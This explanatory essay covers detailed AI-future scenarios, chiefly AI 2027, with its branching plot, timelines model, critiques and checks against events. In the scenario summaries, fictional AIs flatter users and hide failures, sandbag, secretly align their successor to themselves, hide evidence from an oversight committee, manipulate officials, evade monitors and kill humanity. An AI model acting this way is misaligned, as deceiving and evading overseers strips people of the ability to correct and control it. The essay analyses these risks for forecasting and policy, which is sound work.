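# Detailed scenarios of good and bad futures with advanced AI, and how they are judged

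## What a specified scenario is and what can be checked in it

People who write about the future of advanced artificial intelligence tend either to make general claims, such as "AI might escape human control," or to write stories with dates in them. AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, which a small group of forecasters published in April 2025, is such a story. In it, a fictional American company, OpenBrain, builds a system named Agent-2, which Chinese spies steal in February 2027. In one of the two endings, the race that follows leads OpenBrain to press on with a later system that its own staff have reason to distrust, until humanity loses control for good. The story describes the same danger as the general claim but gives readers more to assess. They can ask whether Chinese intelligence could really copy the system and whether the company would really press on, and they can check whether anything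 of the kind has happened by the end of February 2027.

A specified scenario describes one possible future by naming the actors, the sequence of events, the mechanism that drives them and the outcome. Some scenarios describe coups or extinction, while others describe decades of medical progress in a few years, a treaty that holds off the most dangerous systems, or a slow, fairly ordinary spread of AI through offices and hospitals.

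### Terms the stories rely on

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work that people can do. Writers draw the line in different places, and the choice of definition can change a forecast by decades. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, lists eight definitions in current use. It also cites a 2023 survey that asked AI researchers when various milestones would become as likely as not. The median answer was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Even with an agreed definition, a system can exist in a laboratory well before firms use it widely or economists can see its effects. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until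 2045 could therefore both be right.

Superintelligence is AI much better than the best humans at virtually every intellectual task, a step beyond AGI. In many scenarios, AGI leads to superintelligence through an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in AI capability that occurs because AI does the research that improves AI. AI Futures Project splits AI progress into two parts. Developers can add compute, the computing capacity used to train and run AI systems, or they can find better algorithms, which get more ability out of the same compute. In an intelligence explosion, AI systems find better algorithms, these produce more capable systems, and those systems do the next round of research faster.

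Even rapid progress can run into limits. Suppose human researchers halve the cost of training a given model every year and would reach hard limits after five to ten years. If AI does the same research a hundred times faster, each halving takes 3.65 days, and it reaches those limits after about 18 to 37 days. The cost then stops falling, having dropped by a factor of between 32 (five halvings) and 1,024 (ten). So a writer whose story depends on an intelligence explosion has to decide how much room for improvement is left, as well as how fast the research goes.

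Misalignment is a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users intend. It can arise because developers train these systems rather than programming their behaviour line by line. A company can write down the goals and rules it wants and train a system on them, but it can't look inside the system to confirm that it learned them, so it has to judge by the system's behaviour. Misalignment also comes in degrees. In AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, who co-wrote that story, describes a progression from systems that act out of line with human goals to systems that have different goals of their own.

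An existential catastrophe is either human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. People could survive the second kind. 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, describes a future in which automated systems pursue measurable stand-ins for what people want (such as fewer complaints about the police instead of better policing) and grow too complex for anyone to correct. In one version, nobody dies as a result, but humans lose all influence over their own future.

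### Scenarios, forecasts, plans and arguments

Forecasts give probabilities, which scenarios usually lack. In January 2023, for example, the forecasting team Samotsvety put the chance of AGI, or of AI with similarly transformative effects, at about 28% by 2030, according to Sarma and colleagues. The British Government Office for Science sets out five futures in *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), but describes them as "not predictions" and declines to estimate how likely each one is. It distinguishes between possible, plausible, probable and preferred futures. A scenario can be plausible, meaning that it is coherent and contradicts nothing known, and still be improbable. Officials use the five futures to see how a policy would fare in each. *Scenario planning for AI x-risk*, an essay on the risk of existential catastrophe, recommends the same method, arguing that neither AI experts nor forecasters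 can predict the field reliably.

Probabilities are awkward to include in a story. *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, an October 2025 essay from AI Futures Project, gives an example: "Then, with 38% probability, the United States nationalizes AGI." Lifland pointed out on AXRP that a story built from the most likely course for each month will also probably be calmer than the real world. If each month brings a 3% chance of some wild event, such a story will never include one, yet the chance of at least one over three years is 1 − 0.97³⁶, or about two in three. Lifland and his co-authors instead tried to match the large matters (timing, misalignment, the role of government) to what they thought most likely, and filled in the rest with specifics they did not expect to come true. Lifland recalls giving the particular goals of the story's AI a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%.

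A scenario written as a plan recommends a course of action. *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project's next large project after *AI 2027*, describes an agreement between the United States and China that delays superintelligence until 2040. The group calls it "a recommendation, not a prediction", whereas its stated goal for *AI 2027* was predictive accuracy.

One text can be several of these things at once. *AI 2040* is a plan in the form of a scenario, and the group that wrote it has also attached a forecast. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a July 2026 interview, the group's director, Daniel Kokotajlo, gives their estimate of a 5–20% chance that governments do something like it. He adds that even if they do, there is a roughly 15% risk of total catastrophe. People write plans to change the odds, so a low chance of adoption is a weak objection unless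 it is close to zero. The 15% risk counts against the plan itself, because it remains even after everyone has followed the advice. The only defence is that the alternatives are worse, as Kokotajlo argues.

Writing the plan as a story also changed it. The AI Futures Project wanted both countries to agree to a pause before AI could outdo the best human programmers, but noticed that much of the technology for verifying such a pause did not exist. It says it then added, earlier in the story, a crash programme to build that technology.

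An argument from premises doesn't need a story. Someone might argue that a system able to plan will have reason to avoid being switched off, whatever its goal, because it can achieve nothing once it is off. On this reasoning, such a system will behave well while people are watching, so good behaviour in tests is weak evidence of safety. The argument includes no dates or companies, so a critic has to reject a premise or find a gap between the steps. 80,000 Hours defends the general approach by comparing it to worrying about nuclear weapons in 1945. Anyone who tried then to predict how the danger would unfold would almost certainly have got it wrong, perhaps by expecting more use of the bomb in the Second World War, and certainly by failing to foresee the end of the Soviet Union. They would still have been right to worry. The comparison seems to show that a wrong scenario doesn't refute the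 argument behind it, but it is limited because the bomb had already exploded in 1945, while nobody has yet seen a superintelligence.

### How many accounts are concrete

For *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) at the safety research group Apollo Research reviewed 130 works from universities, think tanks and government agencies to count the usable scenarios. They applied a test of detail, then a check on the subject, then a second test of detail.

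To pass the researchers' test of causal detail, a passage had to show how the outcome comes about. It could narrate in detail the events that lead to the outcome, or give a highly detailed abstract argument about how an AI system could cause it, since a writer could build a narrative from such an argument. The researchers then kept only the 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four published definitions of loss of control, among them those in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI and in the *International AI Safety Report*.

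To pass the test of concreteness, a passage had to end in an outcome specific enough for the researchers to estimate its economic cost, either by matching it to an existing estimate for a similar disaster or by a rough calculation. A passage that ends in regional blackouts can pass, since economists have studied what blackouts cost, but one that ends with "society destabilised" would not. Only 12 passages passed. Four end in human extinction, two in an engineered pandemic, two in the disruption of critical infrastructure, and one each in war, a cyberattack, economic disruption and the manipulation of people.

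Twelve scenarios is a small number for a danger that legislators already write into law, although it isn't a success rate of 12 in 130 works, because a single work can contain several scenarios. Money is also an odd measure of concreteness. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that extinction may have an unfair advantage because its cost is so clear-cut (the top of their scale is $550 trillion), whereas a subtler outcome can fail because it has no clear price. They counted only harms, so the count doesn't show how many good futures anyone has worked out in comparable detail. They also excluded the gradual disempowerment of humans, which they judged too uncertain to handle by this method.

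### Four questions for any scenario

One can check whether a scenario specifies what happens, which some confident proposals fail to do. AI Futures Project quotes the essayist Gwern on the idea that America should beat China to AGI: "Then what?" If the winner has a year before the rival catches up, it could sabotage Chinese data centres, license the technology to Beijing, or simply enjoy the economic growth. "Win the race" doesn't specify what the winner does, but somebody writing the next scene has to decide.

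A scenario may be grounded in a measured trend, a survey, a historical parallel or the judgement of people who have worked in the relevant institutions, and the grounds can vary from one chapter to the next. *AI 2027* relies on trends in compute, algorithms and test scores for its forecast up to the end of 2026, and warns that AI-driven research makes everything after that much harder to predict. Trends also differ in quality. Sarma and colleagues give some weight to trends in compute, which follow from hardware economics, but are warier of benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability, because the leading ones often stop distinguishing between models within two years of release. Claims about what a president or a company board would do generally have less support than either kind of trend.

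A third question is what the author has left unspecified. An 80,000 Hours article retells a scenario from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* in which researchers connect a well-tested AI to the internet, the economy booms, and then "one day, every single person in the world suddenly dies". The article suggests a secretly manufactured biological or chemical weapon but gives no further detail. One reader questioned this least detailed part of the story, replying that no plan in history has gone so perfectly and that an AI attempting something nobody has ever tried would make mistakes.

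Some gaps in a scenario are deliberate, as when the Government Office for Science left British policy responses out of its five futures so that departments could try out their own. Other gaps are easy to miss, especially when an actor, such as a government that signs a treaty and never looks for a way round it, fails to pursue its own interests and the scenario doesn't explain why. The AI Futures Project suggests asking at each point whether everyone has already done what serves them best. This is useful, though real governments sometimes act on pride or whim.

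What would show a scenario wrong depends on the kind of text it is. A dated prediction can fail when its date arrives. A plan is undermined if its steps would not produce the promised result, but it is not refuted just because nobody adopts it. A set of futures without probabilities can hardly be wrong, only more or less useful. Sarma and colleagues propose rethinking scenarios of slow AI progress if AI systems complete software projects of several weeks on their own or automate more than half of AI research. Scenarios of hidden misalignment are harder to test, because a misaligned system waiting for an opportunity looks like an aligned one until the opportunity comes. Supporters of detailed milestones say that critics then have to name the step they doubt, but sceptics answer that a scenario can be implausible as a whole even if each step is plausible.

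### Essential and incidental details

A detail is essential if the scenario's outcome would not follow without it, and incidental otherwise. An error in an incidental detail need not damage the rest of the story. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, China steals Agent-2 from about 25 servers, each leaking roughly 4% of the model. Nothing later in the story would change if there were 40 servers. But without the theft, China would remain well behind, and OpenBrain's leaders would have much less reason to hurry when the warning signs appear.

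Sometimes a technical detail matters to a scenario only because of its effect. In March 2027 of the same story, OpenBrain's systems stop reasoning in written English and begin to reason in "neuralese", streams of numbers that people can't readily interpret. The loss of readable reasoning is essential to the story, but its authors don't insist on neuralese. Events would be much the same if the systems thought in an efficient artificial language or learned to pass each other messages that look innocent to a human monitor. But if the systems kept reasoning in English that mostly reflected what they were doing, researchers would notice misalignment far more easily, and the authors concede that the story would then be "importantly different and more optimistic".

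Readers largely have to work out for themselves which details are essential, because guesses and firm convictions appear in the same plain tense in a narrative. Whether a detail is essential also depends on the outcome in question. In the darker ending of *AI 2027*, the AI systems kill almost everyone with a biological weapon in 2030. Lifland told AXRP that humanity's position in the story was already hopeless by the end of 2027, so the weapon is incidental to the loss of control. Some such act is essential to extinction, though, and Lifland puts the chance that a misaligned AI would kill all humans at less than 50%.

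## AI 2027: a race to superintelligence with two endings

*AI 2027* opens in mid-2025 with AI assistants that can order a burrito but often make mistakes. By December 2027, in one of its two branches, a superintelligence is advising senior American officials and quietly steering them. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, AI advances this far in thirty months because OpenBrain, the leading company, uses its AI mainly to speed up its own AI research.

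### From Agent-1 to the leaked memo

OpenBrain starts three to nine months ahead of its American rivals. By early 2026, its model Agent-1 helps it improve its algorithms 1.5 times as fast as its staff could alone. *AI 2027* calls this ratio the AI R&D progress multiplier, which rises with each new system.

| Date | System | Ability | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | Codes well under close management, but fails at simple long tasks | 1.5 |
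| January 2027 | Agent-2 | Almost matches top experts at designing and running experiments | 3 |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | Codes better than the best humans | 4 |
| June 2027 | Agent-3, organised like a large company | Does most of the research | 10 |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 | Each copy is better at AI research than any human | 50 |

The multiplier applies only to algorithmic progress. Compute supplies about half of AI progress and keeps growing at its usual rate, so the tenfold speed-up in June makes overall progress about five times faster. Adding labour also speeds up algorithmic progress less than proportionally. In March, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, which do the work of 50,000 top coders at thirty times human speed, but algorithmic progress becomes only four times faster because coding is no longer the bottleneck.

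China has about 12% of the world's AI compute in mid-2026, some of it smuggled. Its leader merges the country's AI laboratories into a collective under a fictional company, DeepCent, and sends most new chips to a guarded site beside a nuclear power plant. Chinese spies expect only one chance to steal a model from OpenBrain, so they wait for Agent-2, which they steal in February 2027. The American president responds by ordering cyberattacks on DeepCent, which do little damage, and both countries move military forces around Taiwan. By August DeepCent is two months behind, with a multiplier of 10 against OpenBrain's 25. China approaches the Americans about an arms control treaty, without success.

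Meanwhile, OpenBrain's safety team understands the company's AIs less and less. Agent-3 flatters its users and covers up failures. After further training, the team catches it in fewer lies but can't tell whether it has become more honest or better at lying. Agent-4 is worse, because its training rewarded success at hard tasks but could test honesty only where somebody could check the answer. It ends up caring about success and about advancing AI research, and it treats OpenBrain's rules roughly as a chief executive treats red tape. When OpenBrain has Agent-4 design its successor, Agent-5, Agent-4 plans to make the new model loyal to Agent-4.

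The team finds two inconclusive clues. Adding random noise to Agent-4 improves its work on some alignment tasks, as though it had been holding back, and probes of its internal activity detect thoughts of deception and takeover at odd moments. In October a whistleblower leaks the team's memo to the *New York Times*. Congress issues subpoenas, foreign leaders demand a pause, and the White House sets up an Oversight Committee of company executives and officials to run the project jointly.

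The worried researchers ask the committee to stop using Agent-4. Others reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that DeepCent is two months behind. The committee votes 6–4 to carry on in one branch and 6–4 to slow down in the other, so two members switching sides would change the ending.

### The race ending

OpenBrain makes some quick fixes and the warning signs disappear. In November 2027 Agent-4 completes Agent-5 and gives it one goal, to make the world safe for Agent-4. Agent-5 is very good at office politics, and it learns what evidence would alarm the committee and makes sure none appears. China, now three months behind and frightened by its own researchers' warnings, offers large concessions for a pause, but OpenBrain's leaders ask the president why they should stop when they are winning.

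AI 2027 argues that Agent-5 could take over without mind control, using only the political skill of an ordinary corporate lobbyist, because officials already want to believe it is safe and its advice is excellent. During 2028 it persuades the American military that China is building terrible new weapons, while DeepCent's AI makes the same case about the United States in Beijing. Both countries hand over factories and special economic zones to their AIs, and by the end of the year these sites produce a million robots a month.

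In 2029 the two AI systems negotiate a peace treaty. Its central provision replaces both of them with a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1, which is supposed to serve both nations but serves the two misaligned systems it replaced. For a while people live well, with cures for most diseases and an end to poverty. Then the robot economy runs out of space to expand, and in mid-2030 Consensus-1 kills almost everyone.

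### The slowdown ending and who holds power in it

After the opposite vote, OpenBrain cuts off the shared memory through which copies of Agent-4 communicate, so they have to write to each other in English. It also brings in several dozen outside researchers, who question isolated copies of Agent-4. The copies contradict one another, which is enough for OpenBrain's leaders to shut Agent-4 down.

Its replacement, Safer-1, is still misaligned, but it reasons in English that people can read, so it can't plot unnoticed. Safer-1 is also slower, with a multiplier of 20 compared with the 70 that Agent-4 had reached. To make up for the lost speed, the president uses the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry, to shut down five rival projects and sell most of their compute to OpenBrain. OpenBrain's share of the world's AI compute rises from 20% to 50%.

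By January 2028 the researchers have Safer-2, which is aligned, and by April its descendant Safer-4 is superintelligent. China has no time for similar safety work, and its own system, DeepCent-2, is misaligned. In July DeepCent-2 secretly offers to betray China. Safer-4 agrees to give it a minority share of space's resources and accurately reports the deal to the White House, while Beijing hears only about a peace treaty. In 2030 the AI systems help Chinese protesters overthrow the Communist Party without bloodshed. Most countries then join a world government that uses the United Nations' name but is plainly under American control.

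People in this future have a basic income, fusion power and a superintelligent adviser on their phones that tries to answer honestly, "except on certain topics". Power lies with the Oversight Committee, which after the president's consolidation consists of five to ten technology executives and five to ten officials, including the president. Nobody elected the committee as a body. Its members must all approve any change to the rules the AI follows, and each can read the others' conversations with the AI, which makes plotting difficult. They also let the 2028 election run fairly by giving both major parties equal help from the AI.

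*AI 2027* presents this arrangement as unlikely to last. Voters would eventually notice who controls the AI and ask for that control back. The committee would then have to give it up, perhaps to Congress first, or use the AI to end democracy. An appendix describes both paths without choosing between them, and says the committee's members would probably have settled the matter in private by 2028. So even the good ending leaves open whether people govern themselves. The AI Futures Project doesn't recommend either ending. It made its recommendation later, in *AI 2040*.

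### How the authors built it

The authors wrote one period at a time, asking what would happen next, until they reached an ending. They then discarded the draft and started over, repeating this several times. They wrote the race ending first, and added the other because they wanted a more hopeful one from roughly the same premises. AI Futures Project admits that the hopeful ending was harder to write because they were aiming at a particular result. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it readable.

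AI 2027 also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, role-plays in which participants act as governments, companies or AI systems and their moves produce a scenario. The AI Futures Project says more than 100 people commented on drafts, including dozens of specialists in AI governance and dozens in technical work.

Five research supplements support the story. The compute supplement estimates how many chips each side has and how many copies of a model they can run. The security supplement covers how hard it would be to steal a model. The AI goals supplement surveys the goals that systems like Agent-4 might develop. There is no consensus on what those goals would be, so the story uses one of several hypotheses.

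The story's dates come from the other two supplements. The timelines supplement forecasts when the superhuman coder will arrive, an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, much faster and more cheaply. The takeoff supplement forecasts the steps after that, which in the story are AI that beats the best humans at all AI research by August 2027 and superintelligence in December. For each step, the authors guess how long human researchers would need, then shorten that time according to how much AI speeds up the work. They think the year's progress could plausibly run up to five times slower or faster.

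The authors considered 2027 the most likely single year for AGI, but their median, the date by which they thought AGI as likely as not, was later. AI Futures Project gives medians ranging from 2028 to 2035. The two measures differ because AGI could arrive only a little before 2027 but decades after it, which makes the median later than the most likely year. This explanation was originally in a footnote, and in November 2025 the group moved it to the foreword "to prevent misunderstandings".

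### The timelines model and titotal's critique

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) starts from measurements by METR, a group that tests AI systems. METR tracks an AI's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that the AI completes at a given success rate. In March 2025 the best public model could do 15-minute tasks 80% of the time. Lifland and Jurkovic estimated that this horizon was doubling every 4.5 months and asked when it would be long enough for a superhuman coder.

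Lifland gave a 45% chance that the doubling time stays constant, a 45% chance that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, and a 10% chance that each takes longer. Jurkovic gave the same three possibilities 50%, 40% and 10%.

The shrinking doubling time has an odd consequence. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, the second 4.05, the third about 3.6, and so on. After *n* doublings the elapsed time is

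4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹) = 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months.

The total stays below 45 months, ten times the first doubling time, for any *n*. Infinitely many doublings therefore fit into less than four years, and the horizon becomes infinite in December 2028.

The pseudonymous computational physicist titotal pointed out in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025) that this date depends only on the first doubling time and the 10%, not on the AI's ability at the start or the ability required at the end. When one reader cut the starting horizon in the authors' simulation from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the most likely arrival date was still in mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035.

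The curve's shrinking doubling time also reduces the effect of a large disagreement between the forecasters, from a gap of more than two years to one of about eight months. Jurkovic thought a horizon of about a month and a half of working time would be enough, which takes ten doublings. Lifland thought it had to be ten years, which takes a little over sixteen doublings. The two thresholds fall 45 and 73 months after the start if the doubling time is constant, and 29 and 37 months after it if the doubling time shrinks, before any allowance for cost or for AI's help with research.

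Titotal accepts that the model can still be sound even though its curve goes to infinity, because the curve reaches infinity only after the simulation has stopped at the threshold. But such an unusual curve needs good reasons behind it. Lifland and Jurkovic gave two main reasons for it. The first is that the doubling time was about 3.5 months in 2024–25, compared with 7 months over 2019–25 as a whole. The second is that, for people, moving from one-month to two-month tasks seems a smaller jump than moving from one-day to two-day tasks.

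titotal replied that the recent speed-up rests on very few data points and may be a one-off gain from a new kind of training. The intuition about people may not carry over to AI either, because there are far more worked examples of short tasks to learn from than of long ones. titotal then fitted two accelerating curves to METR's eleven data points. They matched the data about equally well. One gave an infinite horizon by 2030 and the other a horizon of a few months.

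Lifland and Jurkovic preferred a second model, which estimates when AI will reach the top of RE-Bench, a benchmark of AI research tasks, and then adds time for everything the benchmark leaves out, such as working in huge codebases or without ready-made tests. They fitted a curve to the RE-Bench scores, but titotal found that the simulation never used it and instead ran on dates the forecasters had chosen by judgement. The caption of the best-known graph gave the shrinkage as 15%, which would bring the infinity forward from 45 months to 30, but the model used 10%. The graph's line also did not come from the model.

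Lifland replied for himself and Kokotajlo. They paid titotal a $500 bounty for finding the errors, agreed that the graph misrepresented the model, and withdrew an argument about the delay between training a model and releasing it. They still considered superhuman coders by the end of 2027 a serious possibility, and argued that because nobody can forecast this from data alone, a model built partly on judgement is better than none. Lifland estimated that even a reader who rejects the accelerating curve but accepts the rest of the model should put the chance above 10%.

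The corrections mostly moved the forecast dates later. In May 2025, before the critique appeared, Lifland revised both models, mainly to allow for diminishing returns to research. His median moved from August 2027 to February 2029 in the first model and from December 2028 to March 2030 in the second. In December 2025, Lifland and Jurkovic reported a bug that had exaggerated how much AI would speed up research before the arrival of a superhuman coder. In their example, the code gave a multiplier of 3.06 at the halfway point, when it should have given 1.87. This error alone made the forecast about nine months too early. They also added a disclaimer that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment".

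Other readers took intermediate positions. *The practical value of flawed models* praises the critique but defends using imperfect models. Its author had independently put the chance of the accelerating curve at about zero. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* welcomes the substance of the critique but finds that titotal sometimes demands too close a fit to past data.

titotal is right about what the model can support. Its output is mainly the forecasters' judgement in numerical form, and readers who took 2027 for the result of a calculation misunderstood it, with some help from the graphs. This doesn't make the judgement bad, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from the same forecasters, puts the actual pace of events at about 70–90% of the story's.

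The critique covers only one of the five supplements, but a later date would probably affect more than when the committee votes. The AI Futures Project notes that if superhuman coders arrive later, the steps after them will probably take longer too. A slower takeoff would give OpenBrain's safety team, Congress and foreign governments more time to act, and the race ending depends on their having very little time.

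### The charge that it is fiction

The linguist Emily Bender and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus have both objected that AI 2027 is fiction. It is fiction in form, with an invented company and a President who worries about people who flatter him and later betray him.

AI Futures Project answers that the scenario is useful because it is concrete. It concedes that its task is "an impossible task", like predicting the course of a third world war, but notes that the American military still games out a war over Taiwan and learns from it. The authors find questions they had missed when they write out the whole sequence, and others can later use the dated claims to judge who was right.

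This is a fair defence of writing stories, but a weaker one of presenting this story with a running panel of figures beside the text and a link to a simulation. titotal suspects that so many people took it seriously because it mixes a gripping story with apparently rigorous research. Whether readers can tell the measured parts from the guesses matters more here than labels, and the authors came to agree that they had not made this clear enough for the timelines.

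### Where the story is thin

Congress and the courts hardly appear. A footnote explains that they are too slow, too divided or deferential to the president, and too poorly informed to stop OpenBrain. That may be true in the spring of 2027, when few people know what the company has, but it is less convincing after October, when the memo is on the front page and many legislators say stopping AI is their top priority. In the slowdown branch, this anger produces a few payments to people who have lost their jobs. The president is able to consolidate the industry because the rival companies' leaders agree not to sue, and AI 2027 acknowledges that it would otherwise be a legal nightmare.

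Other countries mostly watch. OpenBrain promised to show Britain's AI safety institute its models before deployment, but then defined deployment to exclude use inside the company. European leaders hold summits. Russia hints at countermeasures but never takes them, and the scenario covers three other regions in a single sentence about their "growing irrelevance". Taiwan makes more than 80% of America's AI chips, and Chinese hawks want to act against it, but Taiwan makes no decisions of its own in either branch.

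The public appears mainly in opinion polls. OpenBrain's net approval falls to −35% by July 2027, but the only anti-AI protest whose size the story gives is a 10,000-person protest in Washington in 2026. There are no strikes or blockades of data centres. In the slowdown ending, voters, most of whom had wanted AI to stop, are content by the autumn of 2028, after a treaty and the public release of an AI secretly instructed to improve their opinion of it.

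The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) changes one of the earlier scenario's simplifications. It gives OpenBrain two American competitors only a month behind, since several real companies were close together at the start of 2026. With rivals that near, a company has far less time to be cautious before it loses its lead.

The most serious gap in AI 2027 is that its good ending depends on an alignment method it doesn't specify. OpenBrain aligns Safer-2 with a training method that rewards the right goals instead of the appearance of them. In an appendix, researchers search for this method by trying many kinds of training on Safer-1, reading its reasoning to see which goals it learned, and keeping what works. The appendix also lists some techniques they might use, and suggests spending perhaps 40% of the training budget on alignment instead of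 1%. The search takes about two months, with AI doing most of the thinking.

The search depends on written reasoning that accurately reflects what the system is doing. If it doesn't, researchers who keep discarding models that write down bad thoughts may end up with one that has merely learned to write acceptable ones. Safer-3 requires a second leap of trust because people can't read its reasoning. Safer-2 can, so from then on people rely on each generation to assess the next, and on safety arguments written largely by the AI systems. Some of OpenBrain's own staff beg for more time at this point but don't get it.

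The slowdown ending depends on successful alignment. Without it, the story would become the race ending a few months later. AI 2027 says this branch "makes optimistic technical alignment assumptions". It describes in some detail how Agent-4 goes wrong, but for Safer-2 it gives a research programme and assumes that the programme works.

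## How AI 2027 has compared with events so far

Before *AI 2027*, Daniel Kokotajlo wrote "What 2026 Looks Like", an essay in which he guessed how AI would develop year by year. He published it in August 2021, more than a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Clara Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, went through the essay with him and called the predictions "frighteningly accurate".

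Kokotajlo expected companies to spend more than $100 million on training a model in 2023 and to earn enough to cover it, and they did. He expected the United States and China to start fighting over chips in 2024, but they started in 2022. His best prediction was that by 2025 developers would care less about making models bigger and more about letting them work for longer. They would do this in what he called bureaucracies, where one AI calls on another and a third reviews the work. People now call these agent frameworks. He also predicted that 2026 would be the year of the AI assistant. He says he just asked what the obvious next step was from the technology of 2021, and that he was somewhat lucky with the exact years.

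Kokotajlo did worse on factories and politics. He expected the chip shortage to ease in 2024, but it did not, partly because new chip factories ran late. He thought language models would become agents by learning to play games such as Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation, but companies trained them on coding, mathematics and web research. His largest miss was propaganda. In the essay, partisan AI and AI censorship divide people until liberals and conservatives use separate technology by 2026. Nothing on that scale happened, though Kokotajlo points out that outsiders would struggle to detect subtle influence. He also underestimated how many people would use AI. He expected hundreds of millions of regular chatbot users in 2026, and says there are already billions.

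The success of the 2021 essay is only limited evidence that *AI 2027* will also prove accurate. Kokotajlo told Collier that *AI 2027* looks fewer years ahead, but it goes further ahead in technology. The 2021 essay covered the path from systems that predict text to systems that act. *AI 2027* adds large organisations of AI agents, AI that keeps learning after its release, new designs and an intelligence explosion. Readers are also more likely to hear about an old forecast if it came true.

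### How the authors graded 2025

In February 2026 the AI Futures Project checked its predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. The report uses a pace multiplier, which is 1 if events keep pace with the story and 0.5 if they move half as fast. For example, a company in the story is worth $500 billion in June 2025, about two months after publication. OpenAI reached that value in October, about six months after publication, so on this measure events moved at roughly a third of the story's speed.

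Across all the quantitative predictions, the February result put progress at about 65% of the pace AI 2027 predicted, though the parts of that result differed widely. The group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published in August 2026, put the pace at about 70–90%.

| Measure | AI 2027's prediction | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs | 85% by mid-2025, from 72% | 74.5% |
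| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's valuation | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80% success | Central path of the authors' model | 1.04 times the predicted pace |
| AI's speed-up of research on algorithms | A steady rise | Behind pace |
| Compute | Rapid growth | Mostly on pace, except perhaps the largest training run |

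Some of these results are less clear-cut than they look. The time horizon is on pace if the prediction was the model's central path, but it moved at only 0.66 times the pace of the line on the authors' best-known graph, which contained an error. The research speed-up fell behind mainly because the authors decided they had overestimated its starting value, so their estimate for the end of 2025 was close to their original one for the beginning of the story. The least accurate of these predictions was for SWE-bench Verified, but OpenAI said in February 2026 that the benchmark was no longer useful. Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions.

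The authors judged most of their qualitative predictions to be on pace, though they admitted that some were easy. For instance, companies were already training models to follow a written specification when the story came out. AI 2027 overstated the gap between the top American companies. In the story, OpenBrain leads its American rivals by three to nine months, whereas AI Futures Project put the real gap between the top companies at zero to two months.

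The multiplier also gives new dates for the rest of the story. The takeoff from fully automated coding to superintelligence fills 2027, which is 21 to 33 months after April 2025. At 65% of the pace, those months become

21 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 32 and 33 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 51,

so the takeoff runs from late 2027 to mid-2029. The authors then allowed for slower growth in compute and research staff, which moved it to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

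The 65% figure depends on the averaging method. Seven of the 15 predictions were about compute, which was mostly on pace. The mean of all 15 is 75% and the median is 84%. Grouping the predictions into categories, so that compute counts only once, lowers the averages to between 58% and 66%. The authors prefer the grouped figure because they are less uncertain about the amount of compute than about what AI can do with it. That is a fair reason, but the choice considerably changes the projected takeoff dates. At 84%, the takeoff would run from about May 2027 to July 2028, and at 58%, from about April 2028 to January 2030.

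### Checks by outsiders

*MIT Technology Review* did its own check of AI 2027 in December 2026 and found it largely right about coding, hacking, data-centre spending and global power use for AI, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Finds "AI 2027" Forecast Broadly on Track for Capabilities* (2026). The story's revenue figures were, if anything, too low. It gives OpenBrain $35 billion in revenue for 2026, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had nearly reached that by October.

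The social predictions did badly. The stock market did not rise 30%, and the 10,000-person protest that the story sets in Washington in 2026 did not happen. Opponents of AI had more success with legislation against data centres, which did well in the midterm elections. James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, told the magazine that the promised productivity gains had yet to appear. This is roughly what we would expect if institutions slow the spread of AI, as some critics of the story argue.

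Johannes Haus, a consultant, independently tracks the scenario, which he now divides into 66 testable hypotheses. Until a few weeks before the magazine's article, he estimated that real events were moving at about 70% of the story's pace. In an earlier count of 53 predictions, he classed 14 as confirmed, three as ahead of schedule, ten as on track, four as behind, 13 as emerging and nine as not yet testable. The first three groups make 27 successes, which is 51% of the total but 87% of the 31 predictions with a clear verdict. Haus also noticed that some dangers were arriving before the general abilities that accompany them in the story. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of unknown software flaws on its own about a year before Agent-2 could do something similar in the story.

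*AI 2027* predicted somewhat faster progress than occurred, but it did well compared with most other forecasts, which were too slow. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the 18 months of progress up to October 2026. Superforecasters, the people with the best record of predicting geopolitical events, underestimated AI most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, and mostly only company leaders were too optimistic, though only slightly.

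### METR's estimate and the return to 2027

The authors' forecasts moved later during 2025 and then earlier again. In January 2026, the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that the authors now expected AI to code autonomously in the early 2030s, with superintelligence in 2034. Three months later, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder, an AI that a company would rather keep than its human software engineers, had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

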